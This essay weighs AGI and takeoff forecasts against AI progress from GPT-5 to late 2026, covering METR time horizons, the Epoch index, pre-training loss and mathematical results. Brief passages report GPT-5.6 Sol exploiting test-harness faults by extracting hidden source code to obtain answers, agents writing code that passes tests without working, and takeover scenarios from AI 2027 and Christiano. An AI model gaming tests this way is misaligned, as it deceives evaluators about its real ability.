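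Sacks was nevertheless arguing against a view that people held. According to the introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), belief in a "fast takeoff" was still widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists in September 2026. Progress up to August 2025 had been expensive, visible and shared among several companies, which fits Christiano's account better than one in which a single laboratory surprises the world. Axios drew a suitably limited conclusion from the post, that the fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. But Good and Bostrom were writing about what happens once AI can improve itself without much human help. The models of August 2025 could not do that, so their progress could not be a direct test of the theory.

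### Forecasts with dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, that superintelligence would follow before the end of the decade, and that whichever of the United States and China got there first would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. He got his dates by extending a trend. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and argued that another equally large increase in computing power would produce the equivalent of a top graduate student or better.

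This forecast is about one country pulling far ahead of the others. An American lead over China would be no smaller if five American companies had equally good models, so the close race that Sacks described has little bearing on the forecast.

Kannegieter objected that language models could not reason, might run short of good training data and still made things up. The claim about reasoning has become harder to defend, because in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* mentions. Kannegieter also noted, as sceptics tend not to, that if AGI came ten years later than Aschenbrenner thought, it would still come well before the dates AI researchers had given in surveys. Those researchers saw a 50% chance that complex work such as AI research would be automated by 2060.

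*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is probably the closest match to the prediction that Sacks said had failed. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland has an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. But in their story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is only three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025. In early 2026 several rival models, one of them open-weight, match or beat OpenBrain's best released model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a better one. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company is about six months behind.

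OpenBrain moves decisively ahead only in 2027. In January it has a model that triples the speed at which it finds better training methods, and it keeps the model to itself. By March it is running 200,000 copies of the next model, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times their normal speed. This makes the search for better methods only four times as fast, because programming is not the only thing that limits research. By the end of the year AI is better than people at everything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called that pace roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be five times slower or faster. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, misaligned AI turns on people in 2030 at the earliest, once machines can run enough of the economy to do without human workers.

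In the story's version of 2025, agents can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks, while more specialised agents are beginning to change programming and research. Academics, journalists and policymakers show "continued skepticism" that AGI could come soon. Sacks's post fitted that last prediction, but scepticism from some officials was easy to predict.

The table sets out what these people had claimed and how the claims stood when Sacks wrote and in December 2026.

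| Author | Date | Claim | Falls due | August 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Someone will probably build an ultraintelligent machine, which would set off an intelligence explosion | End of 2000 | Date missed; explosion untested | No change |
| Bostrom | 2014 | A take-off of minutes to years is likelier than a slower one, and a fast one could give one project a decisive lead | No date | Not due | Not due; no project has such a lead |
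| Christiano | 2018 | World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one; many companies compete | No date | Many competitors; no doubling | Many competitors; no doubling |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | AGI as soon as 2027; superintelligence this decade | 2027 to about 2030 | Not due | Not due |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Unreliable personal agents, useful coding agents | 2025 | Mostly right so far | Mostly right |
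| *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI that outdoes the best programmers, then everyone at everything | March to December 2027 | Not due | Not due |

On the day of Sacks's post, Good's date was the only one in the table that had passed without the predicted event. Neither Good's forecast nor Christiano's depended on a runaway leader, and Aschenbrenner's depended on one only among countries. Bostrom thought a runaway project was likely if the take-off was fast, and *AI 2027* described one, but not before 2027.

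Some expectations of very fast progress had failed by then, and these failures are better evidence for Sacks than anything in the table. *AI 2027* predicted that by the middle of 2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The best actual score was 74.5% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments that models might by then complete about half of programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Eleven days after Sacks's post, he acknowledged that this had not happened (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. When the time was nearly up, Zvi Mowshowitz put the true figure at about 40%.

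But other people had expected too little progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They gave it a 2.3% chance, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, about three weeks before Sacks's post. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

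### How much an uneventful summer can disprove

Mowshowitz replied that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", had ruled out very little. He wrote that people who talked this way, when pressed, turned out to have a remarkably narrow period in mind. He compared them to a man who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war is growing and announces in 1911 that the danger has passed. He also compared them to someone who heard in November 2019 that Covid was probably coming and decided in February 2020 that it was a false alarm because nobody he knew had it.

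Mowshowitz chose two warnings that came true, and a sceptic could list plenty that did not, but his point about timing still holds. In early 2025, a forecaster might have given a 2% chance that one model would pull far ahead of the rest by August, a 48% chance that this would happen between then and 2030, and a 50% chance that it would not happen by 2030. Sacks's observation that it had not happened by August should lower her estimate of it happening by 2030 from 50% to about 49% (48 out of 98), unless the closeness of the race is also evidence about the years ahead.

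If she had expected the leader's advantage to be growing already, she should lower her estimate further. A race in which companies overtake one another every few weeks is also hard to reconcile with the upper end of OpenBrain's three-to-nine-month lead. How much this closeness indicates about a later take-off depends partly on models that companies have not released.

Mowshowitz himself thought AGI was practically impossible in 2026 and would have bet heavily against 2027. His tentative single-year estimate was 2031. He disagreed with Krishnan because he thought the absence of AGI in 2025 was weak evidence about 2030, and the arithmetic supports him on that point.

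### The forecast that moved back and then forward

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had begun moving their dates later before Sacks wrote his post. In July 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* saying that a correction had pushed back their median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half, although 2027 remained a serious possibility. In November they added another note, saying that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians had always been somewhat later. At the launch, they had answered "Sort of no" when asked whether they really thought things would move so fast, and Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

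This distinction is real. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still think the event is much more likely to come later. Readers understandably missed this, because the title *AI 2027* includes only one year and gives no indication of how likely later years are.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus pointed out that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not come this decade. Marcus reported that Krishnan was angry at having been misled, and complained that the story had amounted to marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, since the belief that AGI is close helps them raise money. He had always considered the scenario possible but very unlikely. He declared that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was".

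The later dates support Marcus's complaint that people had treated one vivid story as a forecast of what would happen. But he drew a much bolder conclusion, treating a change in Kokotajlo's estimate of the most likely date as certainty about every year up to January 2029. A forecaster who moves his median from 2028 to 2030 still thinks there is a substantial chance of 2028.

In February 2026 the group checked its predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, while progress on the quantitative ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation about four months late. AI was also speeding up research less than they had predicted. They were assessing their own predictions, but they published the individual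 results for others to check.

In the story, the take-off begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's speed, those 21 months become 32, and the take-off begins in December 2027. The 33 months from publication to the end of the take-off become about 51, so it ends in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the start about six months later, to mid-2028, and the end about a year later, to mid-2030.

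Then the forecast dates began to move earlier. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the summer the group raised its estimate of the actual speed of progress to between 70% and 90% of the speed in the story. It also listed its errors, conceding in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in mid-2026 in the story. The group judged the story's account of China's lag about right, because the lag was four months by one measure and the group suspected that the true gap was larger.

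In the newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human team in the world without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The forecast changed mainly because of a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on how much faster AI was making Anthropic's research. They calculated that, on that one measure, reality was five months ahead of the story.

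So within a year of Marcus's announcement, the people he quoted had returned to dates close to their original ones, and their earlier retreat no longer supported him or Krishnan. That doesn't show the new forecast is right, because estimates that move this far on one report can move back on the next. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 that November, and twelve months later he and his colleagues thought it might well come before 2028. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR reported.

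Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's measurements of progress towards automating AI research reveal little about the further step to AI that outdoes experts in everything. That step might need data from fields where data are hard to collect. A system could design neural networks brilliantly and still lack what an experienced midwife knows. Kannegieter had made the related point two years earlier that nobody has written down most of the world's expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. In 2025 he had been willing to offer large odds against full AGI that year.

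Christiano changed his tone the most. Mowshowitz reported that Christiano, who had argued for a gradual take-off among many competitors, was now predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and was calling for a pause. The forecast was only of a possible takeover, and the twelve months run to November 2027. But Christiano had never based his fears on a single company pulling far ahead, so Sacks's observation that the race was close gives him no reason to withdraw the warning.

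### Whether AGI had already arrived

While forecasters argued about 2027, others said AGI had already arrived. In May 2026, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm whose podcast had interviewed Sacks about AGI the previous autumn, said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had become AGI about three months earlier, with the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. He said they gave better answers than almost any available expert "in 99% of cases". ForkLog noted that this was his personal assessment and that he cited no scientific definition or industry consensus. Both he and his firm have investments in AI companies.

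In August Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, made a more careful claim on another of the firm's programmes. According to the summary of Achiam and Jaffee (2026), *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, he believed that society might already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it. He thought that people had got used to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years before, and that the biggest changes might come gradually.

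Andreessen's test, whether a model answers questions better than an expert would, is undemanding because most jobs involve a good deal besides answering questions. A surgeon's assistant who knew everything about anatomy but could not be trusted alone with a patient would pass. Andreessen described the most advanced programmers in Silicon Valley as running about 20 AI agents at once and checking their results every ten minutes. That is close to the division of labour Sacks had in mind when he said that AI works "middle-to-middle", which he had offered as a reason to think AGI overhyped. The two investors could therefore agree about how programmers used AI and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

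OpenAI's economic definition is stricter. Lifland and colleagues use a still stricter standard, top-expert performance on virtually every mental task, and in November 2026 they were still forecasting when AI would meet it. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that companies could build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. Whether he was right depends on which of these standards is closest to what he meant.

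Sacks used the most demanding definition of AGI, a superintelligence beyond human control. In the November 2025 interview, he said the belief that AGI was two years away was going out of fashion. Two years from that interview is November 2027, so the prediction still has eleven months left.

Suppose that by then AI can do most office work, several companies sell it at similar prices, and people still decide what it is used for. By OpenAI's definition, AGI would have arrived within the two years. Sacks could correctly reply that no godlike machine had appeared and no company had gained a decisive lead. Whether warnings like Christiano's were right would still be unsettled, because in his account people lose control gradually, and the early years of that process might look much the same.

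## Whether GPT-5 showed that progress had slowed

People had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4. If GPT-5 was only slightly better than the models already on sale, AGI might be further away than Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner thought, whatever Sacks made of the release. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with.

### Several models under one name

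In its system card, the technical document that accompanied the release, OpenAI described GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model that worked through harder ones at length before answering, and a router that chose between them. The router chose based on how complex the question was, whether it needed tools such as web search, and whether the user had typed something like "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

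OpenAI had released its previous reasoning model, o3, in April 2025, less than four months before GPT-5. Subscribers who used o3 already had most of the improvement, so for them GPT-5 was a modest upgrade. Someone who had only used the free, fast models might notice a much bigger difference if the router sent their question to the reasoning model.

OpenAI also wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run. In remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, Altman said the company was short of chips and could have made "another giant model", but would then have had to disappoint many of the people who wanted to use it. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* put the cost of processing a million tokens (words or parts of words) at $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5, a fall of about 90%. GPT-5 could also take in about twelve times as much text at once as GPT-4.

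OpenAI very likely used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT had taken more computing power to train than the one before it. For GPT-5, OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. This supports Mowshowitz's objection that GPT-5 was a poor test of whether bigger models still get better.

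The launch went badly. Transformer listed a broken router, tight usage limits and an unpopular change in the model's personality. When the router failed, a hard question could go to the fast model, and the user could not tell that a better one was available. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning. Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, whose flattering manner many of them missed. OpenAI restored it, along with the menu for choosing a model, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

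Most of these complaints were about the product and had little to do with how capable the best version was. Altman had made matters worse by comparing the use of GPT-5 to having an adviser with a doctorate in any subject. Yet Obsolete reported that he told journalists business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the release. The customers who paid most therefore seem to have been less disappointed than the reviewers.

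### GPT-5's scores beside o3's and GPT-4's

OpenAI claimed records for GPT-5 in mathematics, programming, image understanding and health, but the margins over o3 were small. OpenAI also said in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* that testers had preferred GPT-5's work to o3's on 70% of web-design tasks, which shows a clear preference but hardly a generational advance. The o3 mathematics score below comes from *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, and Obsolete collected most of the older figures.

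| Test | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | No comparable score | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo, late 2023) | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| HumanEval, short programming exercises | 67% | No comparable score | 93.4% |
| METR's time horizon | 5 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

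The software scores come from different set-ups, and Obsolete used a lower figure of 65% for GPT-5. Even at that figure, GPT-5 fixed roughly two in three faults, up from about one in 36 for the earlier model.

Some journalists instead compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that the later step was smaller on many benchmarks. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks he meant, he named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored 67%, and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

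Neither test could have shown another leap of the same size, because GPT-4's scores were already too close to the maximum, a problem known as saturation. On HumanEval, GPT-4 got 33% of the exercises wrong and GPT-5 got 6.6% wrong. GPT-5's score rose by only 26 points, but it made a fifth as many mistakes. Wilkins's numbers were right, but he needed tests with no maximum score to compare the two improvements.

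### METR's time horizon

METR designed its measure to avoid this problem. METR first pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do more than a hundred self-contained computer tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it measures difficulty by the average time of those who succeed, using a geometric mean to limit the influence of one very slow attempt. An AI agent then tries each task six times.

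The agent usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve through the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. It usually finishes them several times faster than the person would.

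METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about one hour to four and a half. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gave GPT-5 a much shorter horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, compared with 20 minutes for the previous best models.

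The result was slightly ahead of the long-run trend. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure that spring with colleagues at METR, found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. At the seven-month rate, the best model should have reached about an hour and 25 minutes by August. Greenblatt calculated that the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025. He also thought that companies had by then trained several models, including GPT-5, with far more computing power than GPT-4, without producing any very large jump.

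By the same measure, GPT-3 had a horizon of nine seconds and GPT-4 had one of five minutes, a 33-fold increase in 34 months, or one doubling every 6.7 months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 27-fold in 29 months, or one doubling every 6.1 months. Obsolete described the smaller multiple as a possible relative slowdown, but there was none after allowing for the shorter interval.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between two and thirty minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Much of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 falls in that range. Not counting doublings within that range, the time horizon doubled about 3.7 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only about 2.2 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This rough calculation suggests that people who were disappointed by GPT-5 may have been right to remember a bigger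 jump in 2023.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tasks by combining many benchmarks, but no model has been tested on all of them. Epoch AI therefore estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. A good score on a hard benchmark then counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

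The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Epoch AI set them by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, it calculated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The pace changed at that starting date. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, a writer who posts as nostalgebraist pointed out that the line, which had been roughly straight, became about twice as steep around the time the first reasoning models appeared. It then stayed roughly straight at the steeper slope. GPT-5 appeared about a year into this faster stretch. The line did not bend downwards over the following year, as it should have if GPT-5 had marked the start of a slowdown.

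### The case for a plateau

The computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest argument that GPT-5 did mark a slowdown, in a *New Yorker* article and in a shorter version on his own site, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* His argument concerns how companies make models, so it has more substance than a complaint about one release.

Companies train a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers refine it for particular kinds of work, often by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Newport attributed the breakthroughs of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pre-training, because OpenAI had made each model bigger than the last and given it more text. He argued that at some point after GPT-4, companies kept making their models bigger but saw smaller and smaller improvements. From about autumn 2024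 they turned to post-training. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In this analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 was a sports car, and the industry had mostly been souping up cars since then.

On this view, the many benchmark records of 2025 reflect real but narrow improvements. A company can tune a model to score very well on competition mathematics without making it much more useful to a hospital administrator. Marcus told Newport that he had not heard many businesses say 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 models. Newport concluded that post-training could bring steadily better products, but not the large leaps that company leaders had promised.

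Several facts from that summer fitted Sacks's account. OpenAI chose to build its flagship, GPT-5, on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, and it used less computing power. Altman had said that chatbots were "not going to get much better". METR also published research, mentioned in Transformer the week of GPT-5's troubled launch, showing that AI agents often wrote code that passed automatic tests but needed more work before anyone could use it.

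### The case for an unbroken trend

Mowshowitz called the reaction to GPT-5 a "reverse DeepSeek moment". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1, a good but not leading model. A well-designed app, a misleadingly low cost figure and fortunate timing convinced many people that China had caught up. He thought similar accidents were now working against OpenAI. People had tried the fast version of GPT-5 when they should have judged it by the reasoning version, and the name had led them to expect a much larger model.

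He also thought they had forgotten what the original GPT-4 was like. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and each release made the next less surprising. He quoted Dean Ball, who was just leaving a job in the White House and who considered the improvement between April 2024 and April 2025 larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also quoted Peter Gostev, who had gone back to a 2023 version of GPT-4 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do.

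Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggested why sensible people saw different rates of progress. He said models were improving steadily at every price and speed, but the improvement looked faster to customers who were willing to pay more and wait longer. Someone asking a free chatbot for a recipe had little left to gain, while a mathematician using the most expensive version might see a large change every few months.

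Altman's remark about chatbots fits this explanation, because he added that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Mowshowitz took him to mean that ordinary conversation leaves little room for improvement, which is a plausible reading.

Transformer conceded more to the critics, describing GPT-5 as a refinement that did not deserve its name. It blamed OpenAI for teaching the public that each whole-number version meant a much bigger model. But on METR's graph, GPT-5 fitted the existing exponential trend. Obsolete doubted that any company would release a model that seemed as big an advance as GPT-4 had until AI could automate AI research, because rivals now released better models almost every month and people compared each one with the best alternative.

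In August 2025 this was the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether progress had slowed, since GPT-5 was on or above the trend on every measure that still had room to show a large improvement. It did not fully answer Newport's argument, because a trend can continue for a while after its original cause has run out, and he had argued that the new cause would produce narrower results.

### Time horizons after GPT-5

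For a few months, the evidence seemed to favor a gradual climb. In August, a commenter replying to tdo argued that GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success was strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right about that year. In November, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's next major programming model at 2 hours 42 minutes and described the advance as on trend.

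The pace then increased. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours.

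| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 1 to 4.5 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 11 hours, counting cheating as failure | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Not reported in press accounts |

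The wide intervals show that METR was running out of hard tasks. In January it had replaced its original collection with a larger one. The change raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, to about three and a half hours, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% (METR 2026). The gap between the two generations more than doubled, although the models had not changed. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% (METR 2026). It warned that results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices, and it considers estimates above 16 hours from the larger collection unreliable.

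GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it exploited faults in the test set-up more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

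On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) summarised the main result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

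At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from the revised estimate of three and a half hours for GPT-5 to about 16 hours by November 2026, compared with the roughly 40 hours in a working week. None of the growth since GPT-5 falls in the two-to-thirty-minute range that Fithian found so easy. Excluding that range, horizons doubled about 2.2 times in the 29 months before GPT-5 and about three and a half times in the fifteen months after it.

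The exact figures are unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But such an error affects old and new models alike, so the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

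Epoch AI's index, which uses a different method, leads to the same conclusion. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month. This was 24 points above GPT-5's score fifteen months earlier. The gain works out to about 19 points a year, compared with a previous trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### Whether pre-training had stalled

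Newport's explanation can now be tested more directly, because OpenAI published a record of its pre-training in November 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the publication gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

The record consists of each model's log-perplexity, a number that measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. If that probability is 25%, the penalty is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. If it is 50%, the penalty is about 0.69. Log-perplexity is the average penalty over all the words in a test, so lower is better.

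OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on computer code from its own files. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year at first and 14% a year afterwards.

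The first line gives Newport some support, because OpenAI's pre-training was improving slowly when he wrote. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) considered it common knowledge that the company had failed for two years to scale up its pre-training. According to gw, OpenAI then solved the problem and, around March 2026, released a model that combined two years of delayed research. If so, Newport was right that pre-training was in trouble, but the trouble was temporary and perhaps limited to OpenAI.

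The line Cotra and Denain fitted is also a problem for another part of his argument, because it does not show fast improvement up to GPT-4 followed by a stall. It covers the whole period from 2022, including the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which he counted among the great successes of pre-training. Small changes in log-perplexity may correspond to large changes in what a model can do.

Post-training also improved models more than Newport expected. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning.

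It is still unclear how the two stages combine. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in December and stressed that pre-training loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss improved suddenly, but the Epoch Capabilities Index did not rise as sharply. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

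### From hard sums to open problems

The largest gains came in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, the hardest of which make up Tier 4. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, a month before GPT-5, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

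In November 2026 AI produced results that mathematicians had sought for generations, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A sceptic can therefore no longer rely on the objection that a benchmark, however hard, contains only questions that somebody has already answered.

Another settled a question from the late 1970s about the limits of computation. For a square of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger squares have longer formulas, but the permanent still differs only in having no minus signs. There are quick ways to calculate a determinant of any size, but nobody had found one for the permanent. VP ≠ VNP implies that none exists, because the number of additions and multiplications needed must grow faster than any fixed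 power of the size of the square.

Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the theorem on 23 November, both with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the theorem the most important result of the year in his field, "for now".

These results refute the idea that AI had reached its limits in the summer of 2025. They are weaker evidence against a more modest version of Newport's claim, that the new methods work best on particular kinds of problem.

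### Fast progress and an uneven floor

The largest gains came in mathematics and programming, where, as Sacks had pointed out in May 2025, a computer can check a model's answers. A decision about which disease a laboratory should study next cannot be checked this way, because the answer may not be known for ten years and people may still disagree about it then.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for this sort of judgement. In one, models that could do a week's programming designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, the same models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also quoted the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results.

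The Epoch Capabilities Index does not establish how general the progress is, because nearly every benchmark in it has answers that can be graded. A model could gain 24 points while its judgement hardly improved. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's results greatly exaggerate what models do inside AI companies.

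However, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels. A field in which AI can handle only two-minute tasks may therefore be several years behind programming but improving at about the same rate. Checkable and uncheckable work also overlap. Proof-checking software can confirm a finished proof, but it can't be used to determine in advance which of a hundred approaches is worth a month's effort, so whatever found the proof of VP ≠ VNP had to choose its approach well.

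*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the most direct test of the weak spots. It has 544 questions that people find easy, developed from ones that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues asked each question several times and in slightly different forms, and gave credit only if the model was right every time.

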